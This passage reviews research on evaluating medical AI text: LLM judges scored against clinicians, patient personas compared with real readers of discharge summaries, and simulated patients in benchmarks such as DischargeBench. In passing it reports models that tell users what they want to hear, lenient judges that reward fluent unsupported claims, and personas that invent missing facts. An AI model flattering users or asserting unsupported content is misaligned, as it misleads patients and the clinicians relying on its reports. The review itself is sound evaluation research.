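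The human raters also found unsupported content in five of the 50 answers that the judge had not labelled as hallucination. One answer described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no earlier weights. GPT-4o-mini gave the answers in this group 4 for factuality and 5 for safety. It was given a reference answer but not the patient's record, so it could not have checked the weight history, even if it had been assigned a clinical role.

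Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, tested a chatbot for pregnant women in India. They used Gemini Pro to score answers to 781 real questions on criteria developed with medical experts. They too describe the judge by its model and criteria, not by a clinical role. Early versions of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. In a related fault to the one above, these versions penalised answers that admitted uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims and marked advice as wrong when it followed Indian guidelines.

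Agreement with clinicians improved substantially when the researchers gave the judge the guideline passages the chatbot had retrieved and asked it to check the claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. This is more promising than telling the judge it is a clinician, because it supplies information the judge did not have.

None of these studies tested whether a clinical role makes judges less lenient. The triage results suggest that an emergency physician's role might, since it made models quicker to classify a case as an emergency. But the role also made models overreact in primary care, so it might make a judge reject more sound answers. The effect of an explicit instruction to be strict is easier to check. Li and colleagues describe a model examiner in medical education that marked leniently until prompted to be stricter.

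### When clinicians disagree too

Clinicians disagree with one another, so it is unfair to expect a model judge to agree with them perfectly. This is the reason for comparing judges with a human ceiling, the level of agreement among clinicians themselves. The higher that ceiling is, the less of a judge's disagreement with clinicians it can excuse.

The nutrition and maternal health studies both report that ceiling. Their figures are weighted kappas, which count ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement. In the maternal health study, three medical experts rated 59 of the chatbot's answers from 1 (best) to 3.

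| What the raters scored | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: factuality | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| Nutrition: completeness | 0.623 | 0.752 |
| Nutrition: safety | 0.133 | 0.160 |
| Maternal health: correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Maternal health: communication | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Maternal health: suitability for local users | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The reply is strongest for factuality and completeness in nutrition, where the experts agreed well with one another and the judge came fairly close to that level. Replacing one of several raters with this judge might reduce agreement only slightly on those two criteria, but the invented weight history shows that a judge with good average agreement can still miss a serious error.

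For safety in nutrition, comparing the judge with the experts is almost meaningless. The judge's kappa was even closer to the experts' here, but a judge that scored at random would have a kappa of about 0, only 0.16 below theirs. The experts' average safety scores differed by as much as 1.72 points on a five-point scale, so they were probably applying different ideas of safety. Fatyanosa and colleagues rightly treat the judge's safety scores as unvalidated. The communication scores in the maternal health study have the same problem. Both criteria need to be more specific before anyone can test a judge on them. Clinicians would probably agree more often about whether an answer could delay emergency care than about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for safety.

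Measuring the distance between scores can hide this weakness when most answers get high marks. In the maternal health study, the experts' correctness scores averaged 1.32, where 1 is the best possible score, so a judge that gave every answer a 1 without reading it would have been off by only about 0.32 points. The actual judge's scores differed from the experts' average by 0.29 points, which is only slightly better, though it is also close to the 0.27 points by which an individual expert differed from the other experts' average. Jha and colleagues sensibly use their judge to compare versions of the chatbot during development and leave the final assessment of safety to clinicians.

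In the missing-information study, the two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers, and the same clinician passed the answer in 11 of those cases. GPT-5.5, the most lenient judge, disagreed with that clinician on 11 answers. By this measure, GPT-5.5 agreed with the more lenient clinician at least as often as the stricter clinician did.

Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians were following two defensible policies. One is to ask for the missing information before giving any advice, and the other is to give conditional advice while acknowledging the uncertainty. One test question, about cocaine, broke off mid-word. Gemini noted that the message seemed incomplete, guessed the rest and gave a firm warning. A clinician following the second policy might accept that answer, while one following the first would want the model to ask what the person meant.

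A hospital can't use an agreement statistic to choose between these policies. If it accepts conditional advice, it could reasonably regard GPT-5.5's verdicts as within the range of clinical opinion, though 50 answers are limited evidence. A hospital that wants questions first should use the stricter clinician as its standard, and by that standard GPT-5.5 passed 17 of the 24 answers it should have failed. The hospital needs to choose its policy and write it into the rubric before it compares the judge with anyone.

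## How closely patient personas reproduce what readers understand

A model playing a patient, unlike one playing a clinician, must avoid using most of its medical knowledge. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* by giving the same discharge summaries and questions to 99 people and to personas played by four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6).

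### Four summaries and 99 readers

The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised hospital records. Ma and colleagues chose one for each combination of length (short or long) and difficulty (simple or difficult), judging difficulty by abbreviations, jargon and sentence length. With only one summary of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of other differences between the simple and difficult summaries.

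The readers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They were asked to imagine being patients who had received instructions from their physician. Each person read three of the four summaries and answered ten questions about each, with the text still available. Eight questions were about the content, such as the diagnosis, the medicines and the symptoms that call for a doctor. The other two were about how clear and how difficult the reader found the summary.

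Some of the factual questions, such as "Do you know the name of all your medications?", only measure whether readers believe they know the answer. A reader who has overlooked a medication will still answer yes. The study compares the personas' answers with the readers' answers without marking either as right or wrong.

Each persona prompt was a short description, such as "you are a 25, male with low education level". The attributes were education, gender, age, ethnicity and how often the person visited a doctor or an emergency department, which combine to make 192 personas. The model then saw a summary and a question and replied with a single letter. It answered every question ten times per persona, at a setting that lets answers vary at random. These ten runs show how much the model's answers vary by chance, so they are not equivalent to ten patients. The personas were persona evaluators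 only on the two perception questions, where they rated the text, and on the other eight they answered as a patient might.

### One distance worked by hand

Answers to the perception questions run from A, the most positive, to E, the most negative. For each question, Ma and colleagues counted the steps between the most common answer in a persona group and the most common answer among the matching readers. The modal distance is the average of these counts over all questions.

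When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played people with little education, its most common answer about the clarity of the short and difficult summary was one step from the readers' most common answer. For difficulty, its most common answer was D and the readers' was B, a distance of two steps. The modal distance for this summary is therefore (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. Across all four summaries, the difficulty answers were two steps off each time, for a total of 8, and the clarity answers were off by a total of 5. The average over the eight questions is 13 / 8, or 1.63.

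Real readers with the same education also disagree, so part of any distance is noise. Ma and colleagues therefore randomly split each group of readers in half, measured the distance between the halves in the same way, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows the modal distances for the 48 readers without a college degree and the 50 with one, where lower values mean closer agreement.

| | Perception: no degree | Perception: degree | Factual: no degree | Factual: degree |
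|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Two halves of the readers | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Sonnet's distance from the perceptions of less educated readers was more than four times the distance between two halves of that group. For readers with a degree, Sonnet's distance was only slightly greater than the distance between two halves of the group.

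The perception figures are based on only eight questions, so changing one answer by one step shifts them by 0.125. GPT-5.2's apparent advantage with less educated readers (1.13 against 1.25) is one such step. Sonnet's gap between the two groups is seven steps, which is harder to attribute to chance, although Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it.

Sonnet's ratings were too pessimistic. On three of the four summaries, less educated readers most often chose "very clear", while Sonnet in their role chose a lower rating. It also rated all four as difficult, including the two that the researchers had selected for their simple language. An investigator who relied on this persona would keep simplifying letters that such readers already found clear, and could not tell from its usual difficulty rating which letter needed the most work. The readers' usual difficulty rating did not change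 between summaries either, so the study offers little evidence on whether any persona could rank drafts by difficulty.

### Are facts easier to simulate than perceptions?

Ma and colleagues conclude that personas matched readers more closely on factual questions than on perceptions. The averages in the table support this, but there are many exceptions. The full results compare each of the four models with seven groups of readers, defined by education, sex and use of health care. In 10 of those 28 comparisons, the modal distance was smaller for perceptions. Six of the ten involve Sonnet, which matched every group except the less educated readers more closely on perceptions than on factual questions.

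The perception and factual questions also have different scales. A perception answer can be up to four steps off, while the maximum for a factual question averages about 2.9, so factual distances would tend to be smaller even if the models did equally badly on both. Half of the factual questions also have answers with no natural order, so the number of steps between those answers has no clear meaning.

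The largest disagreement in the study shows how much the score depends on the order of the options. One question asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, and readers could tick several. Fever received 34% of the ticks, chest pain 33% and shortness of breath 32%. Sonnet always chose "all of the above". This counted as four steps because the readers' most common choice, fever, was option A and "all of the above" was option E. But such equal shares suggest that most readers ticked all three symptoms, which is nearly what Sonnet answered. If a few more ticks had gone to shortness of breath, which was option D, the same disagreement would have counted as one step.

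The Sonnet persona's most common answer matched the readers' most common answer on 11 of the 32 factual questions. On the half that offered "yes", "I don't know" and "not provided" as answers, Sonnet matched the readers 24% of the time and Opus 4.6 83% of the time. The models differed this much even though they come from the same company and received the same persona prompts, so a hospital can't take a result for one model as evidence about another.

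### The missing "I don't know"

Across the four models, personas chose "I don't know" and "not provided" less often than readers did. The clearest example is a question about whether the summary identified the patient's other prescriptions. For two of the summaries, between 50% and 80% of readers answered that the summary did not provide this information, while Sonnet always answered that it did.

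The evidence from three similar questions is less certain. Ma and colleagues report that on three summaries Sonnet almost always answered "yes, identified", while 54% to 87% of readers answered "not provided", and they call this pattern "identification optimism". Sonnet's answer was option B, but the description of the method lists the options in the order "yes", "I don't know" and "not provided". If that order is correct, Sonnet almost always answered "I don't know", which would not show optimism. The question about other prescriptions doesn't have this problem, because Sonnet's answer there was option A, which means "yes" under either description.

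It is also unclear whether the personas or the human readers were right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model reads better than the public and so finds information that ordinary readers miss. But the information may have been absent, and the model may have guessed it. The difference hardly matters for testing a letter, because in both cases the persona reports that the letter contains something its readers can't find.

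The earlier draft for the patient who has been injecting fondaparinux says only "started on apixaban". If an investigator asks 20 people whether it tells them what to do with their injections, and 12 say it does not, the draft goes back for revision. A persona with the model's knowledge of anti-clotting drugs can infer that the tablet replaces the injections, so it answers "yes, I should stop them", and the draft passes. Asking 20 personas would not help, because the same model would supply the missing fact in every role.

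The worst error a patient persona can make when checking a text for lay readers is to fill in information the text omits, because it then misses the same gaps as the author. A physician who writes "started on apixaban" knows that the injections stop, so can easily overlook that the text doesn't say so. Lay readers are useful because they can't supply the missing information themselves.

Problems that a patient persona reports deserve different weight from its failure to report any. If it reports that it can't find a telephone number in a letter, a person can check the letter in seconds. But a report of no difficulty is weak evidence that patients will have none.

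### Why a persona can sound confused and still understand

Sonnet made two errors that seem contradictory. In the role of people with little education, it rated the summaries as harder than such people did, yet on two of them it always claimed to have found the other prescriptions. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), which is about personas that judge charts, offers an explanation. A model playing a persona with low literacy generates text that resembles descriptions of difficulty in reading a chart, without experiencing that difficulty. It can easily produce a rating of "difficult" this way, because plenty of writing links little schooling with trouble in reading. To reproduce a reader's failure to find a fact in a particular letter, the model would have to predict which sentence the reader would misread or skip.

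The training text also contains few accounts by people who can't read charts, since writing one takes literacy and an awareness of what went wrong. Education is also an unreliable proxy for the relevant skill. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* notes that people's ability to read charts is only weakly related to their general education, and that a model may confuse the two. Ma and colleagues' prompts specified education but not health literacy, so a persona of a retired nurse's aide who left school early would have started from the wrong assumption about health literacy.

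Investigators can write the missing behaviour into the prompt. The simulated patient with low health literacy in *DischargeBench*, for example, has instructions to hide confusion by nodding or agreeing. This is realistic and matches the behaviour of the readers who called a summary "very clear" while many found information missing. But it makes the persona's rating of clarity useless, because the persona will approve of a letter it was meant to misunderstand. Only a question about what it would do next could reveal the misunderstanding.

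Ma and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of "I don't know" answers to their prompt, which required a single-letter answer and gave the model no way to express doubt. To test this, they had Sonnet and GPT-5.2 explain how the person would interpret the summary before choosing a letter. They used one default persona and 13 runs per question, and measured how much the distribution of answers differed from the readers' on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

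On factual questions about the short and difficult summary, the explanation reduced the gap between Sonnet and the readers from 0.085 to 0.029, but GPT-5.2 barely changed. On perceptions of the long and difficult summary, the explanation did not help Sonnet and helped GPT-5.2 a little (0.189 to 0.154). Readers gave C or D, the less favourable ratings, in 23% of their answers. Neither model ever did, with or without an explanation, which is an extreme case of variance compression.

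### Do models match educated readers better?

Ma and colleagues report that on the factual questions, every model's answers were closer to those of readers with a degree than to those of readers without one. If so, personas would work worst for the patients who most need clear letters. The claim is true of the modal distances, but the gap varies. It is 0.03 for Sonnet and Opus, or one step on one of 32 questions, compared with four steps for GPT-4.1 and six for GPT-5.2. The educated readers also agreed more with one another on these questions, which makes their answers easier for any model to match.

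The claim fails when the comparison includes all the answers instead of only the most common one. Ma and colleagues made this comparison by calculating how many steps apart, on average, one persona's answer and one reader's answer would be if both were picked at random.

| | Perception: no degree | Perception: degree | Factual: no degree | Factual: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
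| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Two halves of the readers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On the factual questions, the two Claude models were slightly closer to readers without a degree, and the two GPT models were slightly closer to readers with one. On perceptions, every model except Sonnet was closer to readers without a degree. These results do not support a general rule that models match educated readers better, though Sonnet's large gap on perceptions appears in both tables.

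This second measure is a poor test of whether a model captures the less common answers, because a model can get a lower, better score by leaving them out. Suppose 30% of readers answer A, 50% answer B and 20% answer C. Two readers picked at random will be 0.74 steps apart on average, so a model that reproduces these shares perfectly scores 0.74. A model that always answers B scores 0.50, even though it never gives A or C, which half of the readers chose. This may be why Opus came closer to the less educated readers on factual questions (0.76) than two halves of those readers came to each other (0.82).

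The education labels may also have had little to do with the match. Readers with and without a degree gave the same most common answer to 33 of the 40 questions. A persona could therefore do well in both roles by giving the general public's most likely answer. To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers would have had to compare these personas with the same models given no persona.

Education may make more difference among patients than it did in this sample. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which included 800 patients, found that those with more education understood reports of their scans better. Of the 48 less educated readers on Prolific, only eight had some high school or less, and 12 had attended college without earning a degree. Leaving out those 12 changed each model's agreement with the readers by at most one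 factual question. But people who answer written surveys for money are probably more practised readers than many patients with the same schooling. Also, only one of the 99 readers was 65 or older.

The results for gender show how much such findings depend on the method. The version of *Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) submitted to the journal reported 88% accuracy for personas defined by education, 97% for male personas and 44% for female ones. In the published study, which used different measures and included newer models, the gap between men and women never exceeded 0.06 steps when all answers were counted. GPT-4.1 did show a large gap in the modal distance for perceptions, 1.25 for men and 0.63 for women, but this difference totals only five steps over eight questions. The 44% figure is therefore not good evidence that current models can't play women.

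### What patients' own ratings measure

For the purposes of the survey, Ma and colleagues' readers had no illness to worry about and no decision to make. A trial at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, which did not use personas, shows what investigators can measure when patients read about their own treatment.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers recruited 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. Each read two plain-language summaries of medical evidence, one on exercise during treatment and one on psychological support. A random half received the summaries published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, and the rest received versions that ChatGPT-4o had written. The registry entry, the University of Split's *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*,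 restricts the trial to women undergoing chemotherapy or radiotherapy and lists five outcomes:

- how strongly the patient intended to do what the summary described, from 0 to 100;
- her score on a test of five questions about the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence;
- her trust in the information, from 0 to 100;
- its clarity, from 0 to 100;
- her confidence in her decision to change her behaviour, from 0 to 100.

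Only the knowledge test has right answers that someone could work out from the text. Whether a woman intends to exercise during chemotherapy also depends on how tired the last cycle left her, whether she exercised before and who looks after her children. Her trust may depend on how the hospital has treated her, and a persona prompt rarely contains any of these details.

The trial found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of summary on any outcome. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers tested whether the differences were small enough to call the summaries equivalent. They were for intention, knowledge, trust and clarity, but the data did not support equivalence for confidence. Patients who read ChatGPT's summary on psychological support were significantly more confident in their decisions than those who read Cochrane's, a difference that a clarity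 rating alone would not have shown.

These results could be used to test patient personas, but checking only the overall difference would make the test too easy. A persona that gave every summary 80 out of 100 would correctly predict "no overall difference" without having distinguished anything. Personas would provide stronger evidence if they predicted that confidence differed for one topic but not the other, or if they predicted the spread of the patients' scores. Even then, they would have predicted only what patients report. The trial did not track whether the women took up exercise, and its researchers recommend that later studies measure what patients do over a longer period.

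### Can a persona speak for patients?

In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) give a reason they would object to using personas in place of patients even if a persona could one day predict all five outcomes well. The group consists of professionals in patient and public involvement (the British practice of having patients and the public help shape health research) and a member of the public. They define lived experience as first-hand knowledge of a condition or its treatment. A language model has no such knowledge and produces text from patterns in its training data. They call it a "category error" to treat that text as lived experience or as a proxy for it.

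Part of Lammons and colleagues' argument is that models invent facts, sound confident when they are wrong, tend to tell users what they want to hear, and are trained on data that may misrepresent minorities. They accept that better systems may reduce these faults, so this part of their argument depends on evidence and could weaken.

The rest of the argument would hold even if a persona were perfectly accurate. Involvement gives patients influence over research that affects them, which a simulation does not. Involving patients also changes the researchers, who learn things they had not thought to ask about, such as which words parents find distressing in a neonatal intensive care unit. A persona mostly answers the questions it is given, while patients can also reject a question and hold the researchers to account afterwards.

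Lammons and colleagues direct much of their criticism at Panelyze, a system that simulates panels of patients. Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) built it and describe it in *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*. Panelyze generates personas and checks that the panel's mix of characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, stays within 10% of census figures. Researchers can edit the personas and their invented life stories. A model then writes a discussion of a research proposal, which runs to 3,000 to 5,000 words and is led by a simulated facilitator. Another model scores the proposal from 0 to 100 against the British standards for public involvement.

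Steele and colleagues defend the system as a "preparatory filter" that should "augment, not replace" human panels. They point out that real panels often consist of articulate people who are free during the day, while other people are missing. In their test on a proposal for a ten-year heart trial, the simulated panel produced objections that clinic visits would cost working people pay and that the drug name "clopidogrel" was less familiar than "aspirin". Researchers could fix both problems before consulting a real panel.

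There is little evidence that such panels represent the missing people. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that personas based on census data are a reasonable proxy for people with the same characteristics, still needs testing. They mention early comparisons in which simulated and real panels agreed on key issues and each raised topics the other did not, but they give no figures. Matching the census gets the proportions of demographic labels right, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that these labels predict very little about how a person will answer. The objection about lost wages is a good one, but a researcher with a checklist could also have raised it.

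The reply is more convincing for finding faults in a text than for representing anyone. A missing telephone number is a fault regardless of who finds it, so nobody has to claim that the persona has lived through an illness. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend using personas alongside human readers to screen draft summaries. A hospital that produces hundreds of discharge letters a day can't convene a panel for each one. If no lay reader would otherwise see the draft, a persona can catch some of the unexplained abbreviations without replacing a human reader.

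Lammons and colleagues answer that even a first step will probably displace patients to some degree, because research teams are short of time and money and a polished simulated discussion makes the real one look dispensable. This prediction about institutions is plausible, though they offer no measurements to support it. The risk is greatest where a hospital could easily have asked patients, for instance when it designs the template or instructions that will shape every later letter. Spending a few hours with a dozen patients would be a small effort given the number of people affected. For such cases, the checklist by Lammons and colleagues recommends asking at least one person who could speak on the question from experience.

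The patient who will receive a letter is usually available to check the draft. The woman with the syringes in her bathroom, for example, is still on the ward when the draft is ready. A persona can flag the sentence about apixaban before she sees it, and a nurse can then ask her to explain in her own words what she will do with the injections at home.

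## Testing generated text in conversation with a simulated patient

In teach-back, a nurse asks a patient to explain in her own words what she will do with, for example, her injections. This checks whether the explanation worked, rather than what the patient thinks of the letter. A language model can play the patient in a similar check. The system under test explains the discharge plan over many turns, and the simulated patient replies according to its persona prompt. A separate LLM judge then scores what the system explained, how it handled questions and what the patient could repeat afterwards.

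The simulated patient in this method doesn't rate anything, so a persona's tendency to approve every letter does no direct harm. But the score now depends on the behavior of two models, the patient and the judge. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which is about psychiatric interviews, treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument because its replies determine what an interviewer can find out and how much effort that takes.

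A conversation with a simulated patient can show whether a system notices confusion or answers a question about leftover syringes, which rating a finished letter cannot. It is a worse test of the letter itself, because the system may explain something that the letter leaves out, and a patient reading only the letter at home would miss it.

### How DischargeBench runs a conversation

*DischargeBench* uses 320 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, 20 from each of 16 groups of diagnoses. The age, sex, race, diagnoses and medicines of each simulated patient come from the record. The researchers then assign four traits:

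- personality: neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious, or a "minimizer" who plays down symptoms;
- education: elementary school, high school or college;
- health literacy: low or high;
- recall of the patient's own medical history: poor, partial or accurate.

The prompt describes each trait as behaviour. For example, patients with poor recall may contradict themselves without noticing, and those with partial recall present guesses as facts. The recall trait and some of the personalities draw on PatientSim, an earlier simulator that, according to UCSF's *AI-Generated Patient Interactions for Medical Training*, lets physicians in training practise with different kinds of patients. Both systems use Llama 3.3 70B to play the patient.

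The model under test, called the educator, receives the discharge note and a list of topics to cover, from the reason for admission to the emergency signs. It also receives the patient's education level, health literacy and personality, which a nurse would have to work out during the conversation. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can adapt to difficulties it has been told about, but not whether it can detect them.

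A third model, the supervisor, compares each of the patient's replies with the persona prompt. It can correct the next reply, or discard a bad one and have the patient try again, but it never changes what the educator says. If the patient stays badly out of character after two retries, the supervisor stops the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation ends once the educator has covered the topics and both sides have said goodbye, after at least 10 turns and at most 100.

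Gemma 4 31B then rates the conversation from 1 to 5 for naturalness, responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. It checks the safety of each clinical claim the educator made, using the two criteria described earlier. It also fills in a checklist of 21 questions about the topics covered, in which a main topic is worth 1 point and a detail 0.5. If the conversation mentions a new medicine (1), its dose (0.5) and how often to take it (0.5), but not how to take it or its side effects, it scores 2 of the 3 points for medicines.

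The fourth score is for comprehension. After the conversation, the simulated patient answers six open questions, such as which symptoms should bring it back to hospital. The judge compares each answer with the discharge note and gives 1, 0.5 or 0. Before the questions, the program deletes the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from the patient's prompt, so that the answers must come from the conversation. But the patient still has the whole transcript, so any forgetting is role-played, whereas a real patient with six new medicines will forget some of them without being told to.

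| Educator | Topics covered | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 0.45 |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano covered almost the same share of topics, but the patients understood GPT-5.4-mini much better. A checklist alone would not have shown this difference, although the two scores do not use identical questions. The topic scores also underrate the explanations, because the questions about care after discharge are about procedures, which many patients didn't need. The judge marked those topics as covered only 19% of the time.

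Every educator had its lowest comprehension score with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, mostly because the distrustful patients could not restate their diagnosis. The simulator explains some of this drop, though the drop may also reflect how well the educators teach. About 16% of GPT-5.5's conversations with distrustful patients never reached a natural end, usually because the patient broke character and the supervisor stopped the conversation, and the benchmark still scores them. If they all scored zero and the rest went as well as with neutral patients, the average would be about 0.67, so the broken conversations could account for at most half of the drop. The persona may account for more. It is prompted to refuse questions that feel intrusive and to challenge what clinicians say, and these instructions remain in force during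 the comprehension test, where a patient who disputes her diagnosis scores the same as one who never understood it.

### What the physicians checked

Two emergency physicians each talked with 48 of the simulated patients. They used a four-point scale to rate how far they agreed that each patient's personality, education, health literacy and recall came across as assigned, and that the portrayal fitted the medical case. They agreed or strongly agreed in at least 91% of ratings on every criterion, and had the most doubts about personality.

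This shows that Llama follows the persona prompt. In the survey, the physicians only had to confirm whether the patient's language reflected its assigned level of education. Having them guess the level from the conversation would have been a harder test.

Physicians also checked the judge. Two rated conversation quality, and three gave the other scores. The table compares the judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another.

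| What they scored | Measure | Physicians with one another | Judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | kappa | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Safety: does the note support the claim? | kappa | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Safety: is the claim good medicine? | weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Naturalness | rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Responsiveness | rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.21 |
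| Clarity | rank correlation | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clinical relevance | rank correlation | −0.03 | 0.26 |

The judge's scores were fairly close to the physicians' on topics and on support in the note. They were further off on comprehension, which is the reason the benchmark needs a simulated patient. The physicians agreed well with one another on comprehension, so the task was clear enough and the judge was less accurate.

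The two physicians' rankings of the 20 conversations they both rated were unrelated on clarity and clinical relevance. One physician gave 42 of 45 conversations the top mark for clarity, so those scores barely distinguished the conversations. The judge's higher correlations on these two criteria therefore don't show that it is better than a physician.

*DischargeBench* may underestimate how often the generated text is harmful. It reports unsafe advice in about 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's claims, and it concludes that the true rates of harm are probably lower than the reported ones because the judge exaggerates harm. A majority of the physicians confirmed only 17 of 35 claims that the judge had labeled harmful, but they also found harm in 4 of 30 claims that it had labeled appropriate. The judge labels nearly all claims appropriate, so its misses affect the true rates far more than its false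 alarms do. Suppose it labels 10 claims harmful and 990 appropriate. At the rates in the sample, about 5 of the 10 would be harmful, and so would about 132 of the 990. Thirty claims are too few for a precise estimate, but even a miss rate of 4%, near the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, would leave about 40 harmful claims undetected.

### How simulated patients differ from recorded ones

For *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected records and word-for-word conversations from 150 outpatients at a gastroenterology clinic in China. They had models play these patients and answer the real doctors' questions, then compared the replies with what the patients had said. Most models, whatever their size, sounded too uniform, too formal and emotionally flat.

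However, the researchers had a model produce about three quarters of the data set's 591 cases by rewriting existing cases with different personas, to balance the mix of personalities and other traits. Experts checked the results, but the "real" answers that simulated patients had to match in these cases still came partly from another model. If models share the same formal tone, this probably makes simulated patients look closer to real ones than they are.

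Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the tone by building each reply in three stages. The first sets out the medical facts, the second adds the patient's personality and emotion, and the third adjusts the wording to the patient's memory, medical understanding and fluency. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) only from 0.205 to 0.220, though word overlap is a crude measure of tone.

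Physicians who talk to simulated patients notice similar faults. *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 conversations about chronic cough or diabetes, in which older GPT models played the patient and which three physicians rated. The physicians complained of wordiness or odd vocabulary in 52% of the ratings, an overly agreeable patient in 31%, a patient who was too easily convinced in 19%, and one who didn't mind being treated by a poor clinician in 18%. The last two faults matter most for testing an educator, since a patient who accepts every explanation doesn't help identify the bad ones.

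### When the patient does the explaining

Suppose an educator tells the woman who has been injecting fondaparinux, "You've been started on apixaban, one tablet twice a day, to prevent clots. Does that make sense?" An over-cooperative simulated patient replies, "Yes, so I take the tablets instead of my injections, I hand the old syringes in at the pharmacy, and I call you if I have heavy bleeding." The educator says, "Exactly," and ends the conversation.

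The transcript now covers the switch, the syringes and the warning sign, so the patient will answer questions about all three correctly, even though the educator explained none of them. A more realistic patient might say only "Yes, thank you." If asked afterwards about her injections, she would answer, "I do one every morning." To prevent this, the educator would have had to ask what she was taking before.

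*DischargeBench* tells its patients to answer only what they are asked, which should make them less likely to volunteer information, but its scoring would not catch it when they do. The patient's prompt lists the medicines taken before admission, the checklist gives credit if "the conversation" discussed a topic, and the comprehension test accepts anything in the transcript, including the patient's guesses. Only the safety audit is limited to the educator's words. Limiting the checklist in the same way would remove the credit for topics that only the patient raised.

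*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems in simulating patients with language models. Models overshare partly because a simulator usually puts the whole case into the prompt, and a model trained to be helpful passes it on. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, found that giving a model the full record produced patients who were factually accurate but unrealistic. When the program retrieved only the parts of the record relevant to each question, the patients disclosed less information prematurely and invented less.

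The simulator in *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) directly controls what patients disclose. It places each patient on six personality scales and keeps a hidden state that determines how the patient talks and what it may reveal at each turn. In the paper's example, a typical simulated patient answers "What brings you in today?" with the pain's duration and severity, two chronic illnesses, two medicines and a father's fatal heart attack. The patient in the paper's simulator answers "My chest hurts!" and mentions the father only when the doctor asks about the family.

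They compared their simulator with 30 recorded primary care visits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It revealed information at about the same pace as the real patients, while earlier simulators revealed most of it at the start. This affected how well models playing the doctor appeared to do on a test of whether care fits a patient's circumstances. Earlier simulators made the test too easy by giving the answer unprompted, and the new one came closest to the error rate of the real visits. But the new simulator's patients don't become more or less open depending on how the doctor treats them, as *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* objects, and this matters for discharge teaching.

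Evidence from outside medicine suggests that simulated users in general, not just simulated patients, are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played the users in the same set of tests for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did, so their feedback would not have exposed the problem.

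### Stereotypes that no single conversation reveals

A simulated patient can also misrepresent the group it portrays. Yesil (2026), in *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes*, summarises a preprint audit of 4,320 simulated conversations about HIV prevention. The researchers varied six demographic characteristics of the patients and asked a fixed set of questions. Anal sex appeared in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Together, the six characteristics explained 32% of the variation in sexual risk.

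The audit separated the written case from the improvised role-play, and the two sometimes erred in opposite directions. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers but then played them as lighter ones. These errors cancelled out in the finished conversations, so checking the conversations alone would have missed both.

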